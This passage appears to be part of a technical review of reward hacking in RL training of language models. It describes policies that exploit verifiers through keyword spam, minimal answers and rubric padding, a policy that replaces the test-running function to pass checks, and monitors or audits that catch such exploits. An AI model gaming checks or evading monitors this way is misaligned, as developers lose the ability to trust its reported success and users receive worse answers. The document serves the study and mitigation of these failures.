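Some reward models favour an attractive style over better substance. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Agentic Reward Modeling* using RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better in substance. The two responses have a similar style in the normal pairs, while the worse response has the more attractive style in the hard pairs. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, chose the better response in 76.7 percent of the normal pairs but only 34.6 percent of the hard ones, below the 50 percent expected from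 guessing. A 70-billion-parameter reward model chose it in only 25.1 percent of the hard pairs. If the check can't detect the difference in substance, training on scores like these pushes the policy towards the more attractive but less accurate response.

### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the request

Instruction following shows how a policy can exploit an incomplete check even without a reward model. A program can test whether a response has the required number of words, but not whether it does what the user asked. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 types of checkable constraint, and trained models with GRPO on other constraints of the same kind. The reward depended only on which constraints a response met.

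One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. An over-optimised model responded with the required words in bold, repeated again and again.

The team therefore added a reward model, which restrains the exploitation of the verifier instead of the other way round. If V is the reward for constraints and S the reward model's score, the combined reward is

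V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. For a prompt with one constraint worth 1, a response earns 2 if it meets the constraint and scores above 7, 0.5 if it meets the constraint but scores lower, and 0 if it doesn't meet the constraint, so meeting the constraint always earns more than failing it. Raising the score further above 7 earns nothing, which limits what the policy can gain from the reward model's errors.

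With several constraints, a response that misses one can more easily outrank a response that meets them all. If each constraint met adds 1 to the reward, a response that meets two of three and scores above 7 earns 3, while one that meets all three but scores poorly earns 2.5.

The table compares versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on preference pairs. The later training used the constraint types in IFEval, the older of the two constraint tests. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the general quality of responses. All figures are percentages.

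| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with the verifier alone lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points. Adding the reward model cut that loss to 1.9 points, but it also reduced the gain on IFBench from 19.1 points to 4.5. Part of the difference may come from the training set-up. The run with the reward model sampled eight responses per prompt and stopped after 1,100 steps, whereas the standard set-up sampled 16 and typically ran for about 2,000. AlpacaEval 2 may also overstate the benefit of the combined reward, since its judge and the reward model could both give high scores to the same styles.

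### The same failure in released models

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in current frontier models. They measured how often responses to IFBench met the constraints, and had three strong language models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. Models that met more constraints tended to answer the request less well.

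DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantive explanation and received an average rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check and received a rating of 2.00.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because an awkward constraint makes a good answer harder to write. Comparing different companies' models also can't establish that training on verifiers caused the loss. Released checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family, provide better evidence. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning met more constraints but had lower response quality than the one before it. That training also included other tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

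Across five configurations of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training on the verifier alone raised the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints met from 26.98 to 44.93 percent, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, which means many of the newly passed checks came with worse answers. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after training.

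### Using likelihood in place of a reward model

Yoon and colleagues then tried to repair the reward without a separate reward model. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The first term on the right measures whether y meets the constraint, and the verifier stands in for it. The second term measures how natural y is as an answer to the request alone, and the usual reward includes no substitute for it. The last term is the same for every response.

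A simple repair is to reward that likelihood, averaged over tokens and computed with the frozen starting model. This created a new exploit, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and therefore have a high likelihood. Their method, CALIF, accepts likelihoods only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one response with the constraint and one without it. The average log-likelihoods of these two responses given the request alone, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, are normally the lower and upper ends of the range. If a new response has log-likelihood ℓ and meets a share v of its constraints, it earns

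v if ℓ < ℓ₀

v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0

0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

For a prompt with ℓ₀ = −1.9 and ℓ₁ = −1.2, a response that meets every constraint earns 1.1 if its log-likelihood is −1.5, 1 if it is −6, and nothing if it is −0.7, which is above the ceiling ℓ₁. Training prompts have at most five constraints, so meeting one more adds at least 0.2, twice the bonus of 0.1. Among responses below the ceiling, one that meets more constraints therefore always earns more. CALIF drops this ordering above the ceiling by design, so a response there that meets every constraint can earn less than one below the ceiling that fails some.

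The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. Constraint figures are percentages and lengths are in tokens.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality, 1–10 | Log-likelihood | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier + likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
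| CALIF without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Training on the verifier alone produced short answers that were improbable as replies to the request, while the direct likelihood bonus produced long, repetitive ones. CALIF avoided both problems, but it improved constraint satisfaction only about a third as much as verifier-only training did. It raised constraint satisfaction to an average of 34.64 percent across all five configurations and left average quality at 4.59, almost the same as before training.

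A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same balance. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty until quality returned to 3.98, the model met only 23.00 percent of the constraints, barely more than at the start. CALIF, in contrast, preserved quality with bonuses from 0.001 to 1. GRPO's normalisation may explain why such a small bonus worked.

CALIF also beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks that use written criteria to judge instruction following, even though its training programs did not check most of those criteria. Training on the verifier alone beat the starting models in only 14.

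The likelihood is still a learned score that a policy can exploit, as the direct bonus shows. The method also assumes that the starting model answers the request well. If it doesn't, the upper limit may penalise a better answer for being more predictable, and the lower limit may protect a bad one.

A language-model judge preserved quality about as well as CALIF. Yoon and colleagues gave the same bonus to responses that a judge rated above its average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu 3 scored 5.43 on quality and met 26.89 percent of constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 percent with CALIF. The judge rewards had an advantage on quality because training and evaluation used the same rating prompt. CALIF's clearest advantage is that it needs little extra compute, at most one more pass through a model that training already keeps in memory.

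### Rubrics that list what to include

For open-ended questions, designers often replace the single check with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion. If criterion k has a positive weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + … + w_d g_d) / (w₁ + … + w_d)

where d is the number of criteria. A rubric covers more of the task than one check, but a policy can exploit both the model that applies it and whatever the list leaves out.

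Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The weaker training verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same responses with the same rubrics but did not supply the reward.

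The team measured verifier failure as the weighted share of newly met criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion counted as newly met if the training verifier marked it as met at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one.

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39 to 65 percent | Rose from 63 to 75 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15 to 21 percent | Stayed at 19 to 28 percent |

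With the weaker verifier, then, the panel would have refused most of the new credit the policy received late in training. The verifier typically erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement or by treating something the response only implied as stated. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise on the medical questions.

Some of the remaining disagreement with GPT-OSS-120B may not be verifier error. On separate responses graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Its F1 scores were 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science, while the panel members' scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3.

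To find failures of the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare responses from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. They used the medical model trained against the stronger verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

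| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2 percent of the weight to criteria that a response can meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent to criteria against errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the others met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

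A yes-or-no criterion is also a weak defence against repeated errors, because only the first false statement lowers the score. Suppose a rubric gives 4 percent of its weight to having no false statements and 5 percent to each of several facts. A response that adds three of these facts and one false statement gains 15 percent of the total score and loses at most 4 percent.

Longer responses contained more incorrect claims, but padding seems to have added errors mainly by adding claims. Across checkpoints, responses to the same prompt that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01).

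A stronger verifier reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. On medical questions, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker verifier and 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even with the stronger verifier on science questions, where the drop was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the rubric. A verifier that applied the rubric perfectly would still reward a response for including facts and would not penalise most kinds of long-windedness.

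The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the fall in quality. Judges had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate response. These standards are reasonable, but they penalise what the rubrics encouraged. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not test a rebalanced rubric, so the link between the rubric weights and the fall in quality is a correlation.

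The effect was smaller on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Judges who saw no rubric rated overall quality only 0.24 points lower and factual correctness 0.42 points lower. HealthBench gives 22.5 percent of its weight to errors and unwanted content, which may explain why its rubric scores agreed more often with these judges. This weighting can't explain the smaller fall in quality, because the policy was the same and the judges did not use the rubrics, so the damage must also depend on the kind of question.

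*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity as common exploits of rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. The synthesis also reports that policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

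### Adding checks one at a time

An obvious response to an incomplete check is to add another check for each exploit that appears. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* does this for multiple-choice medical questions. Models had learned to state the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or to put their reasoning outside that section.

The composite reward subtracts a penalty for each habit. For the first, a small language model turns the reasoning section into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the penalty is half the similarity. For the second, a program counts the words before the reasoning section and applies a fixed penalty if there are too many.

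The team trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested each on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from elsewhere. The table shows results, in percent, for models trained without and with the penalties.

| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, same source | 41 | 42 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2, other source | 20 | 15 | 32 | 36 |
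| Qwen2.5, same source | 34 | 40 | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, other source | 19 | 19 | 45 | 20 |

The penalties clearly reduced violations for Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.2, they helped only on questions like those in training, and both measures got slightly worse on other questions. With 200 questions, most of the accuracy differences could be due to chance.

The violation rate comes from the same kinds of detector that supplied the penalties, so a lower rate could mean that the model reasons properly or that it has learned to avoid detection. The model could lower the similarity by surrounding the answer with a few sentences of medical-sounding filler. It could also move text from before the reasoning section to after it, where the program doesn't count words. Neither penalty tests whether the reasoning supports the answer, so both responses could earn the full reward.

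Peng and colleagues add broader checks to a preference score. Their system, RewardAgent, computes

r = λ r_RM + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

where r_RM is ArmoRM's score, a₁ measures factual accuracy and a₂ measures compliance with constraints. All the weights are 1. A language model first reads the prompt and decides which of the two checks apply.

The factual check compares two responses at a time. It lists the claims where they differ, writes search queries about those claims, gathers evidence and scores each response. Checking only the differences takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. The constraint check has a language model write a short Python program for each constraint, runs the programs and averages the results.

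The table shows the percentage of response pairs in which each version chose the better response, with GPT-4o mini running the checks. JudgeBench tests knowledge. The last column is Peng and colleagues' IFBench, a constraint benchmark unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
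| Without the factual check | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Without the constraint check | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Without either check | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

Each check helped mainly with the quality it tests. The factual check raised the RM-Bench score by 19.1 points but the constraint benchmark score by only 1.9. Adding checks can therefore correct a reward model's neglect of facts and constraints, but there is little reason to expect them to improve qualities that no check covers.

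These checks are also less reliable than matching an answer. By default, the factual check relies on the language model's stored knowledge, and adding a search engine lowered the overall result from 72.5 to 70.3 percent. The formula also puts no cap on the preference score.

Peng and colleagues used RewardAgent to select responses and to build preference pairs for training, and it outperformed ArmoRM alone in both uses. They did not run reinforcement learning, in which repeated updates can push a policy toward responses that exploit the checks. Doing so would require a different factual check or many more comparisons, because the current check compares responses in pairs and a group of eight responses contains 28 pairs.

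Some tasks allow a more direct extension of the check, because a large question consists of smaller ones with known answers. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance, trains a verifier to mark each part of an exam question separately, and the reward is the average mark. A response that solves three of four parts earns 0.75 instead of 0. The verifier agreed with expert marks 96.83 percent of the time on a test set. It can mark questions that a simple program can't, but it still doesn't assess the reasoning, because its training labels were based only on final answers.

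### Prompts without any check

Many prompts have no answer that a program can check. In the exam data that *StructVRM* describes, 37.12 percent of the questions were hard or impossible to verify by simple rules, even though they had reference answers. Requests for advice or a story usually have no reference answer.

If training mixes both kinds of prompt, errors on the unchecked ones can also reduce success on the checked ones, because a single policy learns from both. Suppose a share u of the prompts has no check and the learned score there can vary by L. On the rest, it can vary by w. By the same argument as for the earlier bound, the policy with the highest average reward can lose up to

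w + uL / (1 − u)

in verified success on the checked prompts. With w = 0.1 and L = 1, the limit is about 15 percentage points if 5 percent of prompts have no check, and about 53 points if 30 percent have none. These are worst cases that require a habit to carry over from one kind of prompt to the other. A habit that doesn't affect correctness, such as a flattering tone, can carry over without meeting any resistance from the check.

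Developers can reduce this risk by limiting how long the policy trains on the learned score. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, with rule-based rewards for tasks with checkable answers and preference rewards for general ones, and limited the number of steps that used the preference rewards. Like early stopping, this leaves the reward model's errors in place but gives the policy less time to learn to exploit them.

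The right number of training steps is hard to know in advance. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weaker verifier, the panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. These peaks were not visible in the training reward, which was still at or near its highest when training ended.

The team found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference reached its lowest point within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

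However, the method requires a rubric and misses whatever the rubric omits. With the stronger verifier, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, while judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model.

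## Can verified labels keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes?

Most of the designs so far keep the reward model fixed during reinforcement learning and limit the harm its mistakes can do. Developers can also try to correct those mistakes by training the reward model on the labels the verifier gives the policy's responses throughout training. How far the corrected scores can be trusted then depends on how accurate the labels are.

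### A loop instead of a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model was trained on responses from an earlier model. Suppose it overrates solutions that end with a statement that the work was checked, and only 10 of its 10,000 training responses ended that way. Misjudging all ten would lower its measured accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. If the policy then learns to end half its solutions with such a statement, the same mistake distorts half of all scores.

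Updating the reward model turns each training step into a loop:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects each response.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the labelled responses.
4. The policy takes a training step on a reward that includes the reward model's score.

In the example, about 256 of the 512 responses in a batch from the changed policy have the overrated ending, each with a verdict. The number of labeled examples of a habit is therefore proportional to how often the policy shows it. The correction comes late because the reward model gets few examples of an exploit until the policy has picked it up. Once the habit disappears, new batches no longer contain examples of it, and the reward model may lose the correction unless the developer keeps some old responses in the training data.

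A common loss for the third step is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −V log σ(s) − (1 − V) log(1 − σ(s))

Here s is the reward model's score. The loss is smallest when σ(s) equals the probability that the verifier accepts the response.

### Cooper: training both models together

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) start from VerifyRM, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question, a reference answer and the response. They trained it on 58,700 responses to mathematics problems, using only responses that a rule-based checker and the language model Qwen3-4B both judged correct or both judged incorrect. On VerifyBench, a test for verifiers, VerifyRM judged 89.42 percent of responses correctly, compared with 79.93 percent for the rule-based checker. Ordinary reward models, which don't see a reference answer, scored between 47 and 53 percent.

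During reinforcement learning, the policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and each response's reward is σ(s) alone, so Cooper isn't anchored in the sense of the earlier formulas. Hong and colleagues use the rule only to produce training data for the reward model. They pick one response at random from those the rule accepts and have another language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. They then train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the original above the rewrite.

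The wrong answers used as negative examples were written deliberately because the rule rejects many correct answers. Among 1,098 labelled responses, the rule accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, so the responses it accepts make good positive examples. But 204 of the 738 it rejected were also correct, so using rejected responses as negative examples would have mislabelled more than a quarter of them.

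The table gives accuracy in percent after training on 10,000 problems. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B: average | Llama-3.2-1B: MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.63 | 54.57 | 29.58 | 38.50 |
| Rule only | 57.55 | 57.48 | 34.20 | 42.19 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.70 | 29.17 | 20.70 | 24.80 |
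| Cooper | 58.05 | 58.02 | 34.88 | 42.69 |

Two of the published Qwen averages don't match the benchmark scores beside them, so the table uses recalculated averages. The published average for the frozen reward model, 38.91, would still be a collapse.

Updating the reward model works much better than freezing it. With the frozen model, rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 as accuracy fell, while Cooper's rewards stayed near 0.5. Cooper leads the rule alone by only half a point on each policy, and a second training run could easily reverse that.

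VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout Cooper's training. Only one of the two versions of the reward model collapsed, yet their accuracy on the benchmark was nearly the same. As with the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicted how reliable the model would be under optimisation.

The reason the updates worked is less obvious, because the negative examples are not the policy's own exploits. The updates may have worked because each pair shares most of its text and differs mainly in the answer, which would teach the reward model to rely more on the answer and less on style. When the rule accepts none of the 16 responses to a problem, the method has no pair to train on and can't update the reward model. Hard problems therefore contribute the least to correcting the learned score, even though it has the most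 influence on them.

### PRIME: step scores from outcome labels

A process reward model is harder to keep up to date, because the verifier labels finished solutions and not steps. PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets round this by building the reward model from two language models. One, m, keeps training, and the other, m₀, stays frozen as a reference. The score of a whole response is

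s = β log( m(y | x) / m₀(y | x) )

where β is a small constant. PRIME trains m with the cross-entropy loss above, using only the verdict on the finished response. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens, so the score splits into one term per token:

rₜ = β log( m(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / m₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

These terms serve as token-level rewards alongside the verdict. If β is 0.05 and a token is twice as likely under m as under m₀, its token-level reward is about 0.035. A filler token that is equally likely under both models gets no token-level reward.

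PRIME can update the reward model at every step because the only training data it needs are the policy's latest responses and their verdicts. But the sum of the token rewards has no fixed limit. If filler is common in accepted solutions, m learns to assign it higher probability, and the filler starts to earn reward. The updates correct this only if padded solutions fail the check more often than others, because the labels don't penalize padding in solutions that pass.

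### Training a judge on the policy's own responses

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* separates the two kinds of training. Its method, RLLM, first uses verifiable rewards to train a language model as a judge that reasons before giving a verdict. It then trains the policy, using the judge's comparisons among several responses as the reward. The judge trains on-policy, meaning on the kind of responses it will later score.

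The paper reports that RLLM outperformed both scalar reward models and rule-based verifiers on mathematics and physics problems, whether the answers were easy or hard to check. A judge trained on the policy's own responses also gave better results than one trained on other models' responses, and than judges that were only prompted, including the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. This suggests that matching the judge to the policy can matter more than the judge's size. However, the judge is trained before the policy, so the policy can again drift away from the judge's training data during its own training.

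### What can a copy of the verifier add?

A basic objection to all of these methods is that a perfectly trained reward model would repeat the verifier V, errors included. The cross-entropy loss pushes the reward model towards the probability that V accepts a response. A program that compares answers always returns the same result for the same response, so this probability is either 0 or 1. The better the reward model learns, the less it adds wherever V is available. This fits the earlier finding that a whole-response reward model added nothing to a correctness reward.

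One reply is that a reward model can score an unfinished solution, which the verifier cannot check yet, by estimating the chance that the finished solution will pass. There is little evidence that this helps language models. The earlier experiments with step scores mostly found small gains over rewarding correctness alone, and the clearest speed-up was in training robots. Finer scores for whole responses contribute little. When Hong and colleagues rounded Cooper's reward to 0 or 1, the average on Qwen fell only from 58.02 to 57.86 percent.

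The reward model can also be useful on prompts that have no verifier. The most direct evidence is RLLM, which trained its judge on verifiable rewards and outperformed scalar reward models on instruction-following tasks without checkable answers. Some of that advantage may come from the judge's written reasoning rather than the verified labels. Cooper can't be used on such prompts because VerifyRM needs a reference answer for every question.

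Cooper does show a smaller benefit, since a learned model can accept correct answers that a strict rule rejects. Its reward model, VerifyRM, was almost 10 points more accurate than the rule. But VerifyRM's training labels also depended on Qwen3-4B, which judged about 94 percent of the same responses correctly by itself. VerifyRM's advantage over the rule may therefore come from Qwen3-4B's judgments.

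### What the verdicts cannot reveal

None of these replies helps with wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. They prove that more data from the same verifier can't help with hacks either.

They first ask when hacks take over. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses: a correct one with probability p_G, a hack with probability p_H, and a rejected one. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the ratio of hacks to correct responses changes at the rate

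d/dt log( p_H / p_G ) = (1 − p_G − p_H)(p_H − p_G)

Hacks and correct responses that are accepted earn the same reward, but training reinforces the more common kind faster. If the policy starts with 40 percent hacks and 30 percent correct responses, the ratio of hacks to correct responses grows, and it shrinks if those percentages are swapped.

In larger models, responses share parameters, so hacks that start as a minority can also become more common if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour hacks even more. Moya and colleagues simulated this with small policies that chose among a fixed set of responses. When hacks made up 10 percent of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning. The reward increased in all three cases.

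Nothing in the training record distinguishes these outcomes. Suppose two tasks have the same prompts and the same verifier, which checks only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer. Every accepted response is correct in the first task, where only those two digits matter, but some accepted responses are hacks in the second, where all twelve matter. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both tasks, so the policy receives the same updates and the logs are identical.

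From this, Moya and colleagues derive three limits on any method that uses only the training record:

- It cannot tell whether hacks exist at all, because its detection rate in the second task equals its false-alarm rate in the first.
- Even if the developer knows that hacks exist, it cannot guarantee a correct label for any particular accepted response.
- It cannot guarantee fewer hacks without risking a loss of correct responses, because what counts as a hack under one definition of the task may be correct under another.

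These limits apply both to a reward model trained only on verdicts and to a KL penalty. The results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible task, but success on a particular task is still possible. A reward model that has already learned something about good reasoning from pretraining or human labels has information that the record lacks, and could use it to recognise a hack. Training on the verdicts would then lead it to ignore that information, since each accepted hack enters its training data as a good response.

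### Auditing some of the accepted responses

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. They don't need to audit rejected responses, because their verifier never rejects a correct one. They audit each accepted response with a fixed probability ρ and count every hack they find 1/ρ times, so at ρ = 0.25 each one counts as four.

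From these labels they estimate h, the direction in which a change of the policy's parameters would raise the probability of hacks fastest, and push the policy the other way. Doing this directly can also suppress correct responses that share features with the hacks. Their *projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of h that points along g, the estimated direction of fastest growth in acceptance:

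v = h − ( (g · h) / (g · g) ) g

Each update subtracts a multiple of v. If the step is small and the estimates are exact, this subtraction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct responses.

The team tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, which is much smaller than the models usually used in this field. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the team taught the model three behaviours: solving the task, copying the hint and giving an answer the verifier would reject. Each run then sampled 320 responses over 20 rounds. The table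 shows percentages of test responses, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | None | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
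| Correction without projection | All | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing every accepted response took 292.6 audits per run on average. Auditing a quarter of them took 72.0 and kept about 97 percent of the gain in correctness. The projection sped up learning but made no difference to the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on separate prompts was 85.0 percent with the projection and 65.6 percent without it.

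So few audits were enough partly because hacks were common, making up 56 percent of accepted responses at the start. If they had made up 1 percent, 72 random audits would have missed them all about half the time. The team also scaled the correction to be at least as large as the ordinary update at every step. That may explain why it reversed the trend, whereas Egashira and colleagues found that a perfect verifier on every tenth step only slowed a collapse. Audits are harder outside a synthetic task like this one, because a person or a stronger model has to judge each response and will sometimes be wrong.

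### Penalise a detected exploit or discard it?

If an audit or automatic monitor identifies a response as an exploit, the developer can penalize the response by lowering its reward, or discard it by leaving it out of the policy's update. Discarding is also called screening.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark published on the forum LessWrong, compares the two. Its policy, Qwen3-4B, received a reward of 3.0 for a program that passed the tests and 0.5 for the right format. A flaw in the test set-up let the policy replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the policy did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of responses. In every training run without an intervention, it discovered the exploit within about 100 steps, and the finished models used it on 79 percent of evaluation problems.

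An invented example shows why the choice matters. A policy writes ten responses to a problem it can't solve. Five are honest failures that earn 0.5, and five are exploits that would earn 3.5. The monitor catches four of the exploits. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Treatment of the four caught exploits | Advantage of the one that escapes | Advantage of each caught exploit | Sum over all five |
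|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 2.24 | None | 2.24 |
| Penalty of 3 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| Penalty of 4 | 2.73 | −0.79 | −0.44 |

Discarding removes most of the exploits, but the update still strongly reinforces the one that escapes, and no penalty offsets this. A penalty of 3 only cancels a caught exploit's reward, so the exploit does no worse than an honest failure. With the larger penalty, the update discourages exploits on balance. In general, if the monitor catches a share d of exploits, the penalty must exceed 3/d for exploits to earn less on average than honest failures. That threshold is 3.33 at a catch rate of 90 percent and 6 at 50 percent. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from any innocent response the monitor flags.

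The benchmark used a penalty of 3, and one run failed in this way. Its monitor was a perfect detector with 10 percent of its labels flipped at random, so an exploit still earned 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. The table summarises the main results, with three runs per combination.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0 percent exploits | 0.9 percent exploits |
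| Perfect, with 10 percent of labels flipped | 1 run of 3 learned the exploit | More exploits than with the penalty |
| Probe, a classifier on the policy's internal activations | No run learned the exploit | 1 run of 3 learned it |
| Language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Few exploits | 2 runs of 3 learned the exploit |

During training, the judge classified only half of the responses correctly, but it caught 85 to 95 percent of the exploits. Its errors were mostly false alarms, which harmed coding performance more than they helped cheating. Although the probe was only about 80 percent accurate, it worked better as a penalty than the artificial monitor, which was 90 percent accurate, so accuracy alone did not determine the outcome.

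Discarding flagged responses let a few exploits through even when the monitor was perfect. The policy sometimes replaced the test function and also solved the problem, and the monitor did not count those responses as exploits. They stayed in training, the policy began replacing the test function more often, and some of the resulting programs were wrong. But at equal monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems, because a false alarm removes a good response from the update without pushing the policy away from it.

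*Steering RL Training* tentatively favored penalties, based on only three runs per combination, and a follow-up from the same project weakens the case for them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran ten seeds of each experiment and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Most runs with a simple penalty from a probe or a judge still learned the exploit. The longer training is not the only possible cause, because the monitors also differed from the earlier ones. In particular, the standard probe had not seen examples of this exploit.

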